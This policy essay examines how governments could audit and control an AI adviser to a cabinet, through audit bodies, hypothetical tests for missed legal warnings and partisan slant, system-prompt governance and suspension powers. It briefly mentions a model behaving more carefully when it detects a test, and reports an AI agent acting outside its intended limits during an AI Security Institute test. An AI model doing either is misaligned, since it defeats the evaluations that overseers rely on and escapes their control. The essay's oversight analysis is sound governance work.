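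Much less has come of recommendation 17.2, that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including the technology itself and its fairness, bias and ease of use. The government accepted the recommendation in 2023, but this committed it only to considering the idea. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Attorney-General was still promising a framework that would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*.

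Kate Chaney's bill would implement recommendation 17.2, but according to OPAX's summary it covers "significant automated administrative action", which leaves out policy advice. Australia could therefore pass the bill and set up the audit body, and still have nobody checking an AI adviser to the cabinet.

### Registers, questionnaires and audits

The Dutch government keeps a public register of algorithms, and Britain requires central departments to publish similar records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Outsiders can learn from these records that a tool exists and what it is for, which Robodebt's victims did not know. But each department writes its own records, so officials who misunderstand their system will misdescribe it without meaning to.

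Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to fill in a questionnaire about a system's likely effects before using it. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards, such as review by outside experts. The directive applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so it has the same gap as Chaney's bill.

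The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch government's finances, also examines the algorithms the government uses. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three of the nine met all the court's basic requirements. Public bodies had chosen the other six and presumably thought they were good enough.

The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, has given most of these jobs to one body. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, a new authority will run AI-powered data platforms that support government decisions. It will also set the standards for managing AI and make sure that federal bodies comply. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, chairs the authority, which reports to the cabinet. The announcement does not mention the Cabinet AI Advisor, but if the authority ends up running it, the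 same minister will be responsible both for the adviser's performance and for finding its faults.

| | Power | Independence | Use for a cabinet adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Ombudsman, since 2025 | Direct access to agency records | Outside the departments it investigates | Good at finding hidden papers, less equipped to test a model |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Examines the algorithm | Separate from the ministries | The closest model, if it could see cabinet papers |
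| Dutch and British registers | Publication | Departments describe their own tools | Shows that the adviser exists |
| Canadian directive | Safeguards that depend on a risk score | Departments score their own systems | Little, because it covers administrative decisions |
| UAE authority | Sets standards and ensures compliance | Chaired by a minister, reports to the cabinet | Could fix faults quickly, but has reason not to publicise them |

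A national audit office is the best starting point for checking an AI adviser, because it already reports to parliament and reads papers that ministers would prefer to keep private. It would need technical staff and a law stating that cabinet confidentiality is no reason to refuse it access. Its auditors should also run the adviser with their own questions, since a department giving a demonstration would naturally choose questions that the adviser answers well.

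### Testing for missed warnings

The auditor first needs proposals whose faults are known. Famous failures are a poor choice because a model's training data may include accounts of them. Cabinet papers from the last 20 years are more useful because most have never been public, so they are unlikely to be in the training data. Lawyers can also write new warnings into old proposals.

In a hypothetical test, an auditor collects 200 old proposals that contain a clear legal warning and 200 that are legally sound. The AI adviser writes a one-page summary of each. Lawyers who don't know which group each summary came from note whether it reports a legal problem. The auditor runs the test three times, changing the question or the system prompt between runs.

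To illustrate the results, suppose that a budget round has 51 proposals (the number from Morrison's portfolio in 2015) and that ten of them contain a legal warning.

| What the adviser receives | Warnings missed out of 200 | Chance of missing at least one of the ten | False alarms among the 41 sound proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this for the minister" | 12 (6%) | 46% | About 1 |
| "Summarise the savings and delivery plan" | 40 (20%) | 89% | Fewer than 1 |
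| The savings question, plus a standing instruction to report all legal advice | 4 (2%) | 18% | About 5 |

On the first result, the adviser would have about a 46 per cent chance of missing at least one of the ten legal warnings in the budget round (1 − 0.94¹⁰), even though a supplier could honestly describe it as 94 per cent accurate. If all 51 proposals contained warnings, it would miss about three. The 46 per cent figure assumes that the misses are independent. They may instead cluster, for example in proposals where the lawyer wrote "may require legislation" instead of "is unlawful", and the auditor should read the 12 failures to find out.

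Testing two hundred proposals also gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Twelve misses are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 10 per cent, which would put the chance of missing at least one of the ten warnings between about 26 and 65 per cent. A larger test would narrow this range.

The second row tests whether the adviser performs consistently when the question is reworded. It misses more than three times as many warnings when asked about savings and delivery, even though nobody asking that has tried to hide anything. The standing instruction fixes most of this but produces about five false alarms. A government lawyer could deal with those in a day or two, so the instruction is worth using.

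These numbers don't show whether the adviser is worse than what it replaces. To find out, the auditor should give officials a sample of the same proposals and the usual amount of time, and count what they miss. If they miss 9 per cent, removing the AI adviser would leave ministers less well informed. Governments have rarely had to produce this figure for summaries written by people, even though the Robodebt committee relied on such a summary.

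The auditor also has to guard against a model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test. Mixing test papers into a department's ordinary work makes this less likely, but someone must remove the test papers before they reach a minister.

### Testing for political slant

Political slant is harder to test for because two policies can deserve different treatment. A model that lists more drawbacks for a benefit cut than for a benefit rise may be biased, or the cut may have more drawbacks.

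An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the policy the same and changing only who proposes it. The auditor gives the AI adviser 100 proposals twice, attributing each once to a Labor minister and once to a Liberal one. Suppose the recommendations differ in 15 of the 100 pairs, and 12 of those differences favour Labor. If the party label made no difference beyond random variation, a split at least that lopsided, in either party's favour, would happen only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The auditor should repeat the test with new proposals before accusing anyone of bias.

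This catches favouritism towards a party, but not a general preference for, say, markets over public provision. To detect that kind of preference, the auditor could ask people with opposing politics to read the same set of briefs and mark the arguments they think are missing. If readers on one side keep finding gaps that the other side accepts as real, that is evidence of such a preference. The auditor learns little if each side merely dislikes the other's conclusions.

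### Who can change the adviser?

A test result applies only to the model version and system prompt tested. In the hypothetical test, deleting the standing instruction would raise the rate of missed warnings from 2 to 20 per cent. The adviser would still have the same name and supplier, and ministers would probably notice no difference.

Suppliers also update models to make them cheaper, safer or more capable. Most updates are probably improvements, but a model that is better at mathematics may be worse at reporting caveats. The contract should therefore let the government keep using the old version until the auditor has rerun the tests on the new one.

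In September 2026 a US federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

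The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any supplier that keeps control of its model, so it supports doing more than dropping Anthropic. But an unannounced change is a greater risk to a cabinet than the limits Anthropic wanted, which it had stated openly and the government could accept or reject.

A supplier's own government may also interfere. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, mostly before release, but it has no legal power to make companies hand them over. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that it took 17 days to restore access. A cabinet that depended on an American model could face a similar delay, perhaps while preparing a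 budget.

If the government runs its own copy of a downloadable model, no supplier can alter that copy, but the office that runs it gains more control. In most governments, the obvious candidate is the prime minister's office.

The prime minister's office has good reasons to write some of the AI adviser's instructions. It can reasonably tell the adviser to take the government's election promises as given, since ministers don't need to debate them again in every brief. It would be quite different to tell the adviser to mention legal risk only when asked, or to go easy on the prime minister's favourite projects. Ministers can at least read a cabinet submission and complain about it, but a system prompt they haven't seen would shape the advice to all of them at once.

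Every minister who receives the advice should be able to read the system prompt. Any change to the prompt should need approval from two people in different departments, and the auditor should receive the new text the same day and repeat at least part of the test. Technical staff who can edit the list of approved sources should also be monitored, as the criminal investigation of the Albanian agency that developed Diella suggests.

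### Britain's testers move closer to the prime minister

In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up an AI Taskforce to carry out the government's AI strategy and spread AI through the public sector. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to him. The Taskforce sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and the AI Security Institute moved there too, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). That office now both leads the effort to get departments to use AI and oversees the government's best-known experts on AI's dangers.

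The best argument for the move is that warnings from a distant agency are easy to ignore. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet and can take the Institute's findings there. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the early nineteenth century, when parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but had nobody to enforce them. Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. The Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, and few audit offices could hire such people quickly.

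The comparison with factory inspectors supports the point about expertise, but it also supports the opposing argument, because the inspectors didn't work for the mill owners. If a British cabinet adopted an AI adviser, the prime minister's office would probably own it, or at least be its most important user, so the Institute would be inspecting its own employer.

In early 2025 eWeek reported that a bill planned by an earlier government would turn the Institute into an "arm's length government body". Instead, the Institute has moved closer to the centre of government. In September 2026 Jade Leung, one of the people who built up the Institute, became both its vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both posts could do some good, because the people promoting AI will hear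 regularly from someone who knows how it fails. It would become a problem if the Institute had to judge a project that its vice-chair had advised on. Leung has held overlapping roles before, when she was the prime minister's AI adviser and the Institute's chief technology officer at the same time.

There is some evidence that the Institute can be candid about embarrassing matters. Narayan (2026) told parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that when an AI agent acted outside its intended limits during one of the Institute's own tests in 2026, the Institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. That was to its credit, but the Institute was investigating itself. It has not had to publish a finding that the prime minister's own AI adviser misleads ministers, which would be much harder.

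Burnham split the former technology department three ways, and the government's digital service, which includes the team that builds AI tools for officials, went to a different department from AI policy. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that the reorganisation was a mistake that will make coordination harder. But it has one accidental advantage for oversight, because the builders of the government's AI tools and the Institute's testers now answer to different ministers.

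The Institute's job is also narrower than its reputation suggests. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, it concentrates on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that experts objected when the Institute dropped its focus on bias in February 2025, and that one cited scandals in Australia and the Netherlands. Political slant or a missing legal warning in a benefits brief would probably fall outside its remit today.

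Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the Institute help set requirements for private testing firms than lead the public sector's use of AI. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify those firms. Several other countries' institutes already use the Institute's free evaluation software. A similar arrangement could work for an AI cabinet adviser, in which the Institute would design the tests and the National Audit Office would choose the proposals, run the tests and report to parliament. Private firms could help with the work, but a firm hoping to win the next contract from the prime minister's office would have an incentive to be lenient.

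### What would auditing cost?

The hypothetical test produces 1,200 summaries over its three rounds. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each would need 100 hours to read them all. That is practical once or twice a year, but not every time someone edits a sentence of the system prompt. For small changes, the auditor could rerun 50 proposals overnight and have a lawyer read only the summaries that differ from the previous version's.

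Delay would matter most in the weeks before a budget, when officials will also be most tempted to adjust the adviser. A simple rule would be to freeze the model and the prompt during those weeks, except for urgent security fixes. Ministers would have to put up with a slightly older model for six to eight weeks.

Auditors would also need security clearance, since even a test prompt could reveal what the cabinet is considering. Few people have both the clearance and the technical skill, and most of those already work for the government or its suppliers. An audit office that borrows staff from the department it audits should at least bar them from returning to that department for a year or two. The office could do much of the testing on old cabinet papers and let only a handful of people see current ones.

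The more serious objection is that the auditor, whom voters didn't choose, could influence which policies look respectable. Nobody needs a mandate to report that a summary left out a lawyer's warning, which is a matter of fact, but a finding that the adviser underrates the case for higher taxes is much closer to politics. The auditor should publish the method for the slant test in advance, let the opposition comment on it, and report patterns across many briefs instead of criticising the advice on a live proposal. A hostile or timid auditor could still misuse the role, as can happen with audits of government spending.

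### Who should be able to switch it off?

The prime minister or the cabinet can stop using an AI adviser at any time, but they may be the least willing to do so if it is fast, agreeable and supportive of their plans. The official who runs it should therefore have to suspend it when it fails a test agreed beforehand, for instance by missing more than 5 per cent of legal warnings. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to argue that a failure doesn't count.

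The auditor should also be able to suspend the adviser, perhaps for up to ten working days. It should have this power only if the official has ignored a failed test, someone has changed the model or prompt without disclosing it, or someone has refused to hand over records. If ministers wanted to keep using the adviser, the prime minister would have to order it in writing and send the order to a parliamentary committee, much as a British minister can overrule an accounting officer. An auditor who suspended the adviser for political reasons could delay the government only until the prime minister signed the order, and would have to defend the decision in public.

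A supplier should have to report a dangerous fault at once, but it shouldn't be able to suspend the adviser because it dislikes a government's policy. In practice, a company that runs the model on its own computers can always cut off access, so the cabinet office needs enough trained officials to write the briefs without the model.

Suspending an AI adviser is easier to justify than suspending a system that pays benefits, because people may be unable to pay their rent if their benefits stop. Without the adviser, officials go back to writing summaries, and ministers get fewer of them or wait longer. The threshold for suspending the adviser can therefore be fairly low.

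Suspending the adviser doesn't correct the advice that ministers have already used. If the auditor finds in June that the adviser has been missing legal warnings since March, someone has to identify every submission it summarised in those months, check the original papers and tell the ministers concerned about any warnings it missed. Some of the schemes may already have started, and the department should check those first.
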